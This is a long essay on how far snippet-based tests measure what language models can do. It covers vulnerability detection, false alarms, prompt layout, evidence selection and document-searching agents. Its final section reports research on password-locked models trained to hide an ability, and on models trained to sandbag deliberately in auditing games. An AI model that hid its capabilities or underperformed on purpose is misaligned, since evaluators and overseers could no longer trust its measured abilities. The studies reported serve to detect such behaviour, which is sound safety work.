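Fort acknowledges that his experiments "do not demonstrate that open models can autonomously discover and weaponize this vulnerability". He adds that the prompts often contained hints, whereas a real search starts from a whole codebase with no hints.

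A second test used a subtler flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The prompt included a hint to consider wraparound, which happens when a number grows too large for its storage and starts again from the other end of its range. Even with this hint, only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, explained part of it, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B called the code robust. Fort does not report results for the same prompt without the hint, so it is unknown how much the hint helped.

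### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Critics objected that recognising a flaw in an isolated function is much easier than finding it in a codebase. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) provides some evidence. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models either the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw or only the flawed function, and ran each model eight times with each. The table counts runs in which a model named the flawed function as its main finding and explained at least part of how the flaw works. It omits DeepSeek R1 because Semgrep's figures for that model conflict.

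| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Removing the rest of the file eliminated most of the difficulty for three of the four models. Opus scored zero with the whole file, but in seven of those runs it mentioned the right function after reporting a different problem. Gemini's second zero is also partly due to the scoring. When it saw the function alone, it identified the kind of flaw every time, but not the mechanism.

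Semgrep's headline is that none of the models could find the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". The models did better than that in Semgrep's own FreeBSD tests, unless isolating the function counts as such a hint. But even the whole-file condition gave the models a great deal of help, because Semgrep had chosen the right file from the thousands in FreeBSD. Semgrep also revealed that the file contained a vulnerability by prompting the models to "find the vulnerability in this file".

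Fort anticipates the critics' objection. He divides the work into three stages: scanning a codebase for functions worth examining, detecting flaws in them, and sorting real flaws from false alarms (triage). His test covered only detection. A well-built system can narrow the search first and then pass short pieces of code to a cheap model.

That description of the test is reasonable, but it makes false alarms more important. Nobody knows in advance which function is flawed, so a real scanning stage would also send the model many sound functions. The model is useful for detection only if it can recognise those as sound, and a test on one flawed function cannot measure that.

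In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, including AISLE's claim. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Reported flaws rose sharply after Mythos's release, but the report notes that Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so the rise may partly reflect spending. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in discovery probably came mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered most. AISLE's eight-model test could not have revealed such an advantage.

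### The repaired function

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, AISLE had some evidence on false alarms. Chase Brower, a reader, had given GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function and found that it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and ran six models three times on each version:

| Model | Correct on flawed version | Correct on repaired version |
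|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **All six** | **18 of 18** | **6 of 18** |

The first rate is sensitivity, the share of flawed cases that a model flags. The second is specificity, the share of cases without the target in which the model says it is absent. Here sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 33%.

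GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 gave the same verdict every time, whether or not the flaw was there, so their verdicts alone are no evidence that they can detect it. Their explanations are better evidence, because in the original test all three described the missing check and worked out roughly how much memory was left.

On the repaired version, however, models invented new reasons for concern. The most common was that the length might be negative and get past the new check. In FreeBSD the length cannot be negative. The definition that rules this out is in a separate file, so a window containing only the function would not show it. But Fort points out that the check would have worked even with a different definition, because of how the programming language compares numbers.

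Missing context causes some false alarms. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) attributes 861 of 5,896 false alarms, or 14.6%, to missing information about how functions interact. A model may flag a dangerous-looking operation because the code that makes it safe is outside the snippet. A tester who uses only flawed snippets won't notice this problem, because the model's verdict on them is right even when its suspicion is unjustified.

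Other tests have found the same weakness. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports that some detectors flagged many recent flaws only because they flagged too much, and that a detector that caught a flawed function did not necessarily judge the repaired version correctly. *Beyond True or False* (2026) also checks models' reasons, counting a correct "vulnerable" verdict as a miss if the model describes the wrong flaw. In fewer than 30% of responses, the model reasoned correctly about both the flawed and the repaired version of the same code.

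### One flaw in a thousand functions

False alarms matter so much because flaws are rare. Suppose one function in a thousand is flawed and a model always flags it. If the model's specificity is one third, it also flags two thirds of the other 999 functions, producing 666 false alarms. A reviewer would then have 667 reports to check, only one of which is correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of functions that are flawed,

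share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

With *p* at 0.001 and perfect sensitivity, the formula gives:

| Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 functions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 666 | 0.15% |
| 90% | 100 | 1% |
| 99% | 10 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 50% |

Even a model that is right about 99 sound functions in a hundred would produce ten false alarms for each real flaw.

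The 33% for AISLE's six models comes from a single function, so the first row is not a forecast for them. That function is a hard negative, a case without the target that closely resembles a case with it. It still copies data from the network into a small space, and only the added check makes it safe. Most functions in an operating system look much less suspicious, so the models would probably raise fewer alarms on them. More runs on the same function would not show how many fewer.

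A different hard negative can reverse the models' ranking. Fort also tested a short Java snippet that appears to put a user's text into a database query but discards the text first. GPT-OSS-120b, the only model with a perfect record on the repaired function, wrongly labeled this code vulnerable. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1, which had failed every time on the repaired function, correctly reported that the text never reached the query.

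The false-alarm rate also depends on the prompt and the procedure around the model. Fort's *System Over Model* reports results from a later AISLE scanner that did not steer the models towards the flaw. A partly different set of models was correct in 13 of 18 runs on the flawed version and 17 of 18 on the repaired one. GPT-OSS-20b was right about the repaired version in all three of its runs. Clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent test in which GPT-OSS-20b was also right, and four of five models running on local hardware told the two versions apart without hints. The fifth raised a false alarm on the repaired version but was right in all six reruns.

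The same blogger, clearbluejar, got a more realistic picture of a reviewer's workload by running AISLE's scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files. With Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, the scanner listed 157 possible flaws and kept 30 after its own triage. The blogger checked all 30 against the code and found one real defect. Adding a stage in which the model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the list to five.

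### Quotations that are not there

False alarms would also be a problem for McCammon's podcast, because they would put the wrong clip on air. He tested for them by giving the models quotations from the House session of 12 June 2025 with the previous day's transcript. He told them to return zero for both times if they could not find the quotation. Each model made 90 attempts.

The three OpenAI models never raised a false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised one, and Flash and Flash-Lite raised five each, all on quotations of five or ten sentences. Specificity was 94% or higher for every model. A model that rarely reports a match will raise few false alarms, just as a model that flags everything will miss few flaws, so Flash-Lite's 94% is less impressive than it looks. It found only 44.4% of the verbatim quotations that were in the transcript.

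All of these attempts used full transcripts. McCammon reports no test that used snippets with quotations absent from the transcript, and the full-transcript result may not hold for snippets. A quotation from another day usually resembles very little in the transcript, but his search program selects the sentences most similar to it. A model that receives snippets therefore sees only the most likely false matches, along with an instruction to match the quotation. The program stops if it finds no candidate, but it would still send the model an absent quotation if it found a close match.

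Flash-Lite's 90% with snippets therefore shows that it can usually pick out the right sentences when they are present. It does not show how often Flash-Lite would reject a window that contained only similar sentences. This would be easy to test by running the search program on the same absent quotations and giving the models whatever it returns.

### Adding controls

A tester can prevent most of these problems by including control snippets, which lack the target but otherwise look like the rest. For code, the controls should include repaired versions of flawed functions and ordinary functions drawn at random. The repaired versions show whether a model responds to the flaw itself, and the random ones show how many false alarms to expect in practice. For questions about documents, a control could be a passage on the same subject that does not contain the answer, with "not stated" as the correct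 response.

Scoring the pairs together exposes a model that flags everything. If a model gets credit only for judging both the flawed and the repaired version correctly, one that always answers "vulnerable" scores zero. One that guesses at random averages 25%, which the tester can correct for as with other guessing.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many controls. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent sound functions is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*f*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 sound functions with no false alarms. Some functions assumed to be sound may also turn out to be flawed. The one real defect in clearbluejar's list was a flaw that nobody had yet fixed, rather than the famous one. Someone therefore has to read the alarms on control snippets before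 counting them as errors.

The windows should also come from a procedure that doesn't use the answer. The windows from McCammon's search program met this condition, but those in his control with verbatim quotations did not. When the source is a program, a tester could submit every function in a file and use the same software to write the context for each. The context might still include the fact that a length comes from the network, but this would be true for sound functions too.

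Finally, the prompt should not suggest an answer. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) compares ways of asking models to check code for security flaws. Compared with neutral wording, asking them to identify violations raised the share of flawed code they caught by 16.11 points, while asking them to verify compliance lowered it by 3.51 points. In another comparison, stressing the benefits of letting code through lowered it by 25.38 points. These figures cover only flawed code, so the 16-point rise might reflect a more thorough check or merely more "vulnerable" answers overall.

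A false statement in the prompt can also sway a model's answer. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on code smells, which are signs of poor design. Changing only the prompt's wording reversed between 40% and 72% of their verdicts. The most damaging prompt included a claim that the code had already passed an automated check, and both models tended to agree.

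A neutral prompt for the FreeBSD function would ask whether it contains a security flaw and say that there may be none. Even then, a model may suspect that nobody would ask about a harmless function. The tester can measure that suspicion by using the same prompt for the control snippets, where it will appear as false alarms.

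## Can models find the right passage for themselves?

Flash-Lite matched 90% of reworded quotations to their timestamps, but only after McCammon's search program had found the right twenty or so sentences. An ability like this is available only if a person, a program or the model itself supplies the snippet. Software is enough for quotations because it can locate them by their wording. A question about how many people endorsed a billboard idea gives a text-matching program much less to match. If the model can find the snippet itself, users need only prompt it differently.

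### Changing the prompt and keeping the whole document

Some failures disappear when the model still gets the whole document but it is presented differently. McCammon gave Gemini 2.5 Flash verbatim quotations and tried eight prompts, with reasoning switched off. He put the question before or after the transcript and varied the order of each sentence and its two timestamps. One version kept the speech-to-text service's output format, JSON, which puts each sentence in braces and labels every item. Each score comes from 180 attempts.

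| Order of items | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence, start time, end time | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Start time, sentence, end time | 83.3% | 55.0% |
| Start time, end time, sentence | 72.2% | 38.9% |
| Start time, end time, sentence (JSON) | 83.3% | 52.2% |

Putting the question first helped with every layout, by 9 to 33 points. In models of this kind, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so if the question comes last, the model has to process the whole transcript without being able to use the question.

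The order of the items mattered partly because it changed how often answers were off by exactly one sentence. This happened in 36.7% of Flash's answers with the worst prompt and 5.0% with the best, probably because, when the timestamps come before each sentence, the numbers right after a sentence belong to the next one. Even with the worst prompt, 75.6% of Flash's answers were within one sentence of the target, so in many of its failures, Flash found roughly the right place but copied the wrong numbers.

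JSON scored 11 to 13 points higher than plain text when the items were in the same order. McCammon concludes that plain text generally works better, but the advantage of his preferred layout comes from putting the sentence first.

The six models in his main experiment, all with reasoning switched on, also did better with the question first:

| Model | JSON, question last | JSON, question first | Sentence-first text, question first |
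|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.6% | 90.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7.2% | 22.8% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.4% | 82.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 62.2% | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The two changes together raised Flash-Lite's score sixfold and GPT-5's by only four points. Most of Flash-Lite's gain from the simpler layout came on quotations from later in the transcript. Its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 61.7% on quotations from the first third, but from zero to 28.3% on those from the last third. The simpler layout also used about 30% fewer tokens, so the shorter input may explain part of this improvement.

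The size of a snippet gain therefore depends on how good the full-document prompt was. Flash-Lite found every verbatim quotation when it had only a short window to search. That is 93 points above its score on JSON with the question last, but 56 points above its score on the best full-document prompt. A tester who doesn't try to improve the full-document prompt will credit the snippet with gains that rearranging the text could have produced.

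Reasoning also helped. McCammon reran the best and worst of Flash's eight prompts with four reasoning settings. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to between 93.9% and 96.1% with the best prompt, and from 37.2% to between 71.1% and 76.7% with the worst. Although the worst prompt gained many more points, reasoning removed a similar share of failures from each, 45% to 65% for the best and 54% to 63% for the worst. Raising the limit on reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 20,000 made no clear difference, because Flash used only about 600 to 850 on average. At the prices McCammon paid, 800 tokens of reasoning cost a fifth of a cent.

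A change of a few words can have an even larger effect. In 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2.1 could take in 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, but it often failed to answer questions that depended on a single sentence deep in the text. Willison (2023), in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, reports that Anthropic raised the model's score on one such test from 27% to 98% by starting its reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". Those words don't indicate where the sentence is, so Claude 2.1 must have been able to find it in nearly all the cases where it had failed.

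Prompts like this don't always help. *LongSocialBench* asked 18 models to identify the relevant evidence in an online discussion before choosing an answer, and average accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gained 4.4 points, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B lost 8.8. A general request to reason step by step had similarly mixed effects, from a gain of 11.8 points for GLM-5, an open Chinese model, to a loss of 10.4 for Qwen3-32B. Claude 2.1 had to find only one sentence, but many of the discussion questions require finding several comments and judging each one.

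### Reciting before solving

A model can also shorten its own input. Du and colleagues, who had found that models lost accuracy even when the filler was masked, tested a method with three steps:

1. The model receives the long input and copies out the information it needs.
2. A new prompt combines the copied text with the original question and leaves out everything else.
3. The model answers the new prompt as if it were starting a fresh conversation.

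They tried this with Mistral-7B on school mathematics problems, using essays as filler between the facts of each problem and the question.

| Tokens of filler | Direct answer | Recite, then solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

At the longest length, reciting first raised Mistral's accuracy by 31.2 points. Shortening the input can't explain all of that gain, because reciting also added 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove. Restating the facts may itself help. A better measure is the drop in accuracy caused by filler, which was 35.1 points when the model answered directly and 9.5 when it recited first. Reciting therefore prevented nearly three quarters of the loss.

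In this test, the facts were always at the start of the prompt, where they were easy to find. The result shows that a model can avoid much of the length penalty by copying out a passage it can already locate, but the test didn't measure whether the method helps when the passage is hard to find.

Du and colleagues got smaller gains from GPT-4o on RULER, an established long-context benchmark. They used two tasks in which the model has to find the answer in one or more of many documents. On the harder task, reciting first added 2 to 4 points at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. But between the shortest and longest inputs, accuracy fell by almost as much with recitation (7.8 points) as without it (8.0). One likely reason is that longer inputs also made it harder to pick out the right text to recite. On the easier task, the method made no difference at 128,000 tokens.

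The method also adds a way to fail, because a model that leaves out a necessary fact in the first step can't recover it in the third, when it no longer has the document. A model that answers directly may still notice the fact while working on the problem. Du and colleagues found that poor recitation made open models do worse on RULER than answering directly did, but they published no RULER scores for those models.

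### Predicting where to look

The *LongSocialBench* researchers compared several ways of narrowing a discussion without using the right answer. In one, a separate prompt predicted the relevant part of the discussion. In another, the model chose comments or groups of replies and then answered from those alone. These are averages for the same 18 models:

| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
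| Full discussion | 43.9% |
| Predicted part of the discussion | 44.9% |
| Comments the model chose | 42.1% |
| 20 comments chosen by a search program | 37.2% |
| 50 comments chosen by a search program | 39.0% |
| Gold evidence | 55.0% |

The predicted part raised accuracy by one point, compared with 11.1 points for the gold evidence. With only 18 models, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. When the models chose the comments, only three of the 18 improved. Opus 4.7, the strongest on the full discussions, fell from 56.0% to 55.3%.

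Search programs did worse because they ranked comments one at a time, by how well each matched the question. A reply such as "exactly" may be needed to count who agreed with a proposal but share no words with the question. Even when the programs selected fifty comments instead of twenty, they found only about 31% of those that contributors had marked as evidence. They found all the evidence for at most 3.5% of the questions.

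Picking out single comments also removes the exchanges around them. Shuffling the comments without removing any lowered accuracy to 40.4%. The models averaged 41.1% when they received the largest branches of the discussion, chosen without regard to the question. They scored lower when they received the comments that best matched the question, although the branches may have contained much more text.

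Opus 4.7 did better with a more structured method, in which it listed the relevant comments, labelled each one according to the question's criterion and then combined the labels. On 510 questions, it scored 70.0% this way, compared with 63.1% when it reasoned freely about the full discussion and 66.7% with the gold evidence. The lead over the gold evidence is only about 17 questions and could be chance. But the result suggests why reading the right comments isn't always enough. The structured method made Opus judge each comment separately, and it made most of its mistakes on these discussions when judging comments.

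### Agents that search long documents

An agent can search for relevant pages, read them and use what it learns to search again. *XL-DocBench* (2026) tests this on 1,519 questions about annual reports, regulations, clinical guidelines and other long texts, some of which have more than 2,000 pages. Experts marked the pages that support each answer, and 73% of the questions need more than one page.

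The researchers compared three agent systems with direct reading, in which the model received as much of the document's text as would fit in 80% of its context window.

| Model | Direct reading | SimpleDoc | MDocAgent | DeepRead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% | 44.0% | 35.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.8% | 40.6% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 38.3% | 33.0% | 28.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.8% | 34.4% | 31.1% | 22.6% |
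| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.6% | 36.7% | 24.0% | 25.5% |

The agents beat direct reading in only five of the fifteen comparisons. Some of those wins may have come from searching text that didn't fit in the direct prompt. The documents averaged about 227,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2 could take in only about 102,000. GPT-5.4 had room for about 800,000 tokens, so its gain of 6.7 points with SimpleDoc is better evidence that searching itself can help.

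The overall scores also combine the ability to answer questions with the ability to recognize when the documents contain no answer, which is the case for about one question in seven. On these questions, GPT-5.4 correctly said there was no answer 70.6% of the time when it read the documents directly, 60.7% with SimpleDoc, 27.6% with DeepRead and 22.0% with MDocAgent. The researchers suggest that a search returns partly relevant pages, which lead the model to answer anyway.

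The ranking changes without those questions. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.4 answered about 32% of the remaining questions correctly by direct reading, 33% with DeepRead, 37% with MDocAgent and 41% with SimpleDoc. MDocAgent was therefore better than direct reading at finding answers that existed, and its lower overall score came from answering questions it should have declined. With Claude Opus 4.6, on the same remaining questions, MDocAgent roughly matched direct reading, DeepRead was about ten points worse and only SimpleDoc was better.

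A high score on the unanswerable questions can also mislead. When GPT-5.2 received the documents as page images, it got 88% of the unanswerable questions right but only about 12% of the answerable ones, so it seems to have declined to answer far too often.

To separate finding the right pages from using them, the researchers tracked how often each agent had reached the marked pages after each round of searching, and how often it answered correctly. They conclude that agents with the same final score can have different weaknesses.

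Results for different kinds of question support this. With SimpleDoc, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 55.2% on counterfactual questions, such as recalculating a figure under a changed assumption. Accuracy fell from 30.8% to 28.0% on coverage questions, which require checking a whole set of items. This may be because a few well-chosen pages are enough for a calculation, while a single missing page can leave a list incomplete. The counterfactual result appears to come from only 58 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

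The researchers did not test the models on the marked pages alone, so it is unknown how much more a perfect search would have added.

### Searching code without hints

AISLE's later scanner did not steer the models towards the FreeBSD flaw. The models missed the flaw more often than in the first comparison, but they raised far fewer false alarms on the repaired version. The average of their success rates on the flawed and repaired versions rose from 67% to 83%, although the two tests did not use exactly the same models.

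Someone still had to choose the function for that test. Clearbluejar's run over about 50 FreeBSD files was closer to a real search, but it could not measure how many flaws the scanner missed, because nobody knows how many other flaws the files contained. To measure misses, a tester could run the scanner on old versions of many files whose flaws have since become known, without identifying the files to it.

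### Three scores side by side

Researchers can score a model on the full input, after it narrows the input on its own, and when it is given the right evidence. Comparing the three scores shows how much of the gain from a snippet the model can achieve without being given the passage.

| Task | Model | Full input | Self-narrowed | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of filler | Mistral-7B | 35.5% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
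| Discussions, model chooses comments | Average of 18 | 43.9% | 42.1% | 55.0% |
| Discussions, model lists and labels comments | Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.1% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

Mistral's evidence-supplied score is its accuracy on the problems without filler. Reciting closed 89% of the gap between that score and its score on the full input. When the 18 models chose their own comments, they closed none of the gap. Opus exceeded the third score because it changed both which comments it used and how it judged them.

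The two-step model helps to explain the difference between the first two rows. Suppose a model extracts the evidence it needs with probability *r*, then uses it as well as it would use a supplied snippet. If it always fails when the extraction fails, then

self-narrowed score = *r* × snippet score

Narrowing therefore improves on the full-document score only if

*r* > full score / snippet score

The right-hand side is the same ratio that estimates how often the model finds the passage when it answers directly. If there is no length penalty, narrowing helps only if the model searches better as a separate step than it does while answering. It may, since searching is then its only task. If there is a length penalty, the ratio underestimates how often the model finds the passage when answering directly, and narrowing can help even if the search doesn't improve.

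Mistral had to extract the facts in only 50% of cases to break even (35.5/70.6). By the same formula, it extracted them in about 94% of cases, which is plausible because the facts were at the start of the prompt. The 94% figure is slightly too high, since reciting also helped when there was no filler.

The discussion questions have four options, so the scores need correcting for guesses. After that correction, the 18 models had to find the necessary comments for 63% of the questions to match their accuracy on the full discussions. Their score with the comments they chose implies that they found them for 57%.

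## Is a snippet score the most a model can do?

A snippet score is not the most a model can do, although developers sometimes treat it that way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, includes a test that gives the model each question and all the Wikipedia articles annotators used to answer it. The report calls this an "upper bound for model performance". Xia describes gold evidence more cautiously, as a reference that is "not a guaranteed ceiling". On his synthetic texts, Qwen2.5-14B did better with fragments from a keyword search than with the gold evidence.

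A model may be able to do more than its snippet score indicates. The snippet may have left out something needed for the task, the task may depend on the whole document, or a different prompt might have worked better.

### Excerpts that don't make sense alone

Annotators usually mark the sentences that state an answer, but those sentences may refer to a person by a pronoun or use a term defined pages earlier. Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023), in *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*, studied how much context people need to rewrite an excerpt so that it makes sense by itself. Earlier researchers had found that the surrounding paragraph and the article and section titles were enough for 80% to 90% of Wikipedia sentences. For excerpts from scientific papers, the same context was enough only 20% of the time, and adding the paper's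 abstract raised this to 50%.

In one of their example sentences, some researchers say they tested "our system" on a collection of recorded speech and cite reference number 42. The sentence doesn't identify the researchers or the source of the recordings. Sometimes the passage that explained one unfamiliar term contained another, so readers had to look further back.

These figures cover everything a reader would need to understand an excerpt, but answering a test question may require much less. McCammon's models could match a quotation to its timestamps without knowing what the speaker was talking about.

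An excerpt can also mislead. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) examined systems that search the web and write reports with citations. It used GPT-5 mini to check whether each source supported the whole of an excerpt taken from it, and labelled the excerpt "snippet missing context" if it didn't. This happened for about seven excerpts in each of two systems, or 3.8% of 189 in one and 6.4% of 110 in the other. The rates are low partly because an accurate excerpt passes this check even if it omits a fact that the report's writer needed.

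### Functions that depend on other code

Missing context is a bigger problem in tests of whether models can find security flaws. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on using machine learning to detect such flaws. In 88% of them, the model had to decide whether a single function was vulnerable from that function alone.

Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the functions, the fixes and any published reports. They judged that only 151 of the 300 functions had caused a flaw, and they needed information from outside the function to establish that each one was vulnerable.

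One function divides by a number that its calling code passes in. The program crashes if that number is zero, but this can't happen if the calling code always checks for zero first. Between 40% and 47% of the flaws in each dataset depended on such inputs, and another 43% to 52% depended on what other functions did.

A model that sees only a function can't check how programs call it, which limits the model's score. Suppose the same function appears in ten programs, and six of them check for zero before calling it. The function is safe in those six programs and vulnerable in the other four. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text can be right at most six times out of ten, however good it is at analyzing code.

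Risse and colleagues use a strict standard, since a reviewer can often suspect a flaw without being able to prove it. AISLE's models, helped by a hint in the prompt, flagged the FreeBSD function without having to prove the flaw. The datasets can also make models look better than they are. A simple classifier given only how often each word appeared in a function scored about as well as the best published systems.

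Choosing functions that developers repaired without changing any others doesn't solve the problem, because a reader can recognise some of these flaws only by looking at other code. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) gives two examples.

*VULPO* (2025) describes a case where adding the right code changed a model's answer. A function in the Linux kernel calls a second function to get a piece of text and uses the result without checking that there is one. The second function can return nothing if the computer runs out of memory. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, consistently called the code safe when its prompt contained only the first function. It recognised that the check was missing once the prompt also included the code of the functions being called. Its failure on the shorter snippet was therefore not evidence that it was unable to recognise this kind of flaw.

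Showing a model more of the code around a snippet may not help, because the function it needs can be in another file. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) compares showing a model the exact faulty lines with showing it a wider window around them. The wider window led to more successful repairs in 4 of 12 set-ups and fewer in 7.

*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) also found that nearby code added little. Sam-Bodden told models which code to edit and either outlined the rest of the file or deleted it. On 70 problems that required changes to several files, models fixed no more with the outline than without it. The code to be edited was much harder to replace. A model answered 27 of 45 questions about its behaviour when given the code itself, but only 4 when given a written summary.

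A tester can check whether outside code matters by giving the model several versions of each snippet. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) uses three: the function alone, the function with the functions it calls, and the function with the functions that call it. If a model does better with either longer version, its score on the function alone understated its ability.

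### When the whole document matters

A short snippet isn't enough to answer some questions. Counting how many times members of the House mentioned a particular bill, or confirming that a speaker never mentioned it, requires checking the whole transcript because any sentence could contain a mention.

A model could at least split a count into parts by counting the mentions in each window of twenty sentences, and a program could add up the results. But McCammon's 2,772 sentences would fill 139 windows. Even if the model counted correctly in 95% of windows, it would get all 139 right less than once in a thousand attempts, though some errors might cancel out in the total.

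Checking a document for contradictions is harder to divide into parts, because the conflicting statements may be far apart. A model that read a fifty-page document one page at a time would miss any contradiction between two pages, and there are 1,225 pairs of pages where one could occur.

In *Not Search, But Scan*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) test this kind of reading with ScholScan, a set of 1,800 questions about errors in 715 scientific papers. They created many of the errors by having Gemini 2.5 Pro make coordinated changes to different parts of a published paper. Others came from reviewers' criticisms of rejected papers. Ten experts checked an initial 3,500 questions and discarded nearly half. The questions don't specify the error, so a model has to select which statements to compare.

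A model earns credit for finding the error, citing the right evidence and explaining the problem, and loses some for reporting unrelated errors. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 30.3 out of 100 with the full text. Li and colleagues gave one of the others, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3, only the pages that contained the evidence:

| Type of error | Full paper | Gold pages |
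|---|---|---|
| All types | 17.4 | 24.5 |
| Data handling | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Calculations and formulas | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Language and expression | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Giving Qwen3 the gold pages recovered only 9% of the points it had missed. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that received the pages as images, scored slightly worse with the gold pages, 6.5 instead of 7.0.

These scores do not measure the most the models could do. Qwen3 received text that software had extracted from images of the pages, and the extraction damaged many formulas and tables. GPT-5 scored 13.8 on calculation errors when it saw the images and 4.7 when it received the extracted text. Qwen3's score of 7.4 on those errors may therefore be due more to the extraction than to the model's mathematical ability.

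The gold pages also change the task. Someone can choose the two pages that contradict each other only after finding the contradiction. A model that receives just those pages still has to notice the conflict, but it doesn't have to keep track of the rest of the paper.

A search program can't easily choose the pages either, because the question contains nothing to match. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested a search program called NV-Embed-v2 on questions about British public health guidance. Each question had one right passage among 5,358, and the program put it in the top five 96% of the time. On ScholScan, the same program's top five results included only 38% of the evidence. When Qwen3 used those results, its score fell from 17.4 to 6.8. The other three search programs also lowered its score.

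*LooGLE v2* (2025), a benchmark of questions that depend on widely separated parts of a text, reports a similar pattern. Models generally scored lower when given selected passages instead of the full text, and usually lower still with fewer passages. The exception was texts of more than 256,000 tokens, where a large selection could produce higher scores than the full text. Those texts were so long that the software removed the middle before the model saw them.

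### What a failure shows

Success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure is. If a model repeatedly gives right answers that it could not have guessed, remembered or copied from a hint, it can do the task under at least some conditions. A failure shows only that this prompt, with this snippet, didn't produce the right answer.

In McCammon's pilot, GPT-4.1 nano succeeded with snippets three times and failed fifteen times. It can therefore sometimes match a reworded quotation, but it was unreliable with that prompt. These results don't show how it would do with a better prompt.

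More attempts with the same prompt don't remove this uncertainty. If a model fails twenty independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate with that prompt is below 14%. That bound doesn't apply to other prompts, such as the structured one that helped Claude Opus 4.7 with online discussions.

The order of the passages can matter too. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, about 10,000 tokens of passages selected from a long document. The model answered 76.0% of the questions correctly when the most relevant passages came first, and 84.1% when the same passages were in their original order. A tester who tried only the first arrangement would have underestimated the model by about eight points.

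Evaluators therefore try to rule out fixable causes of failure before concluding that a model lacks an ability. The 2024 elicitation guidelines from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, distinguish real failures from "spurious" ones, which modest further work on the prompt, tools or training could fix.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, can bring out abilities that prompts miss. To test this, researchers need a model with a hidden ability they already know about. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, without the password, often recovered the hidden ability in full.

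The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators ran a related experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the full performance of the underperforming models. It sometimes also improved the ordinary models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

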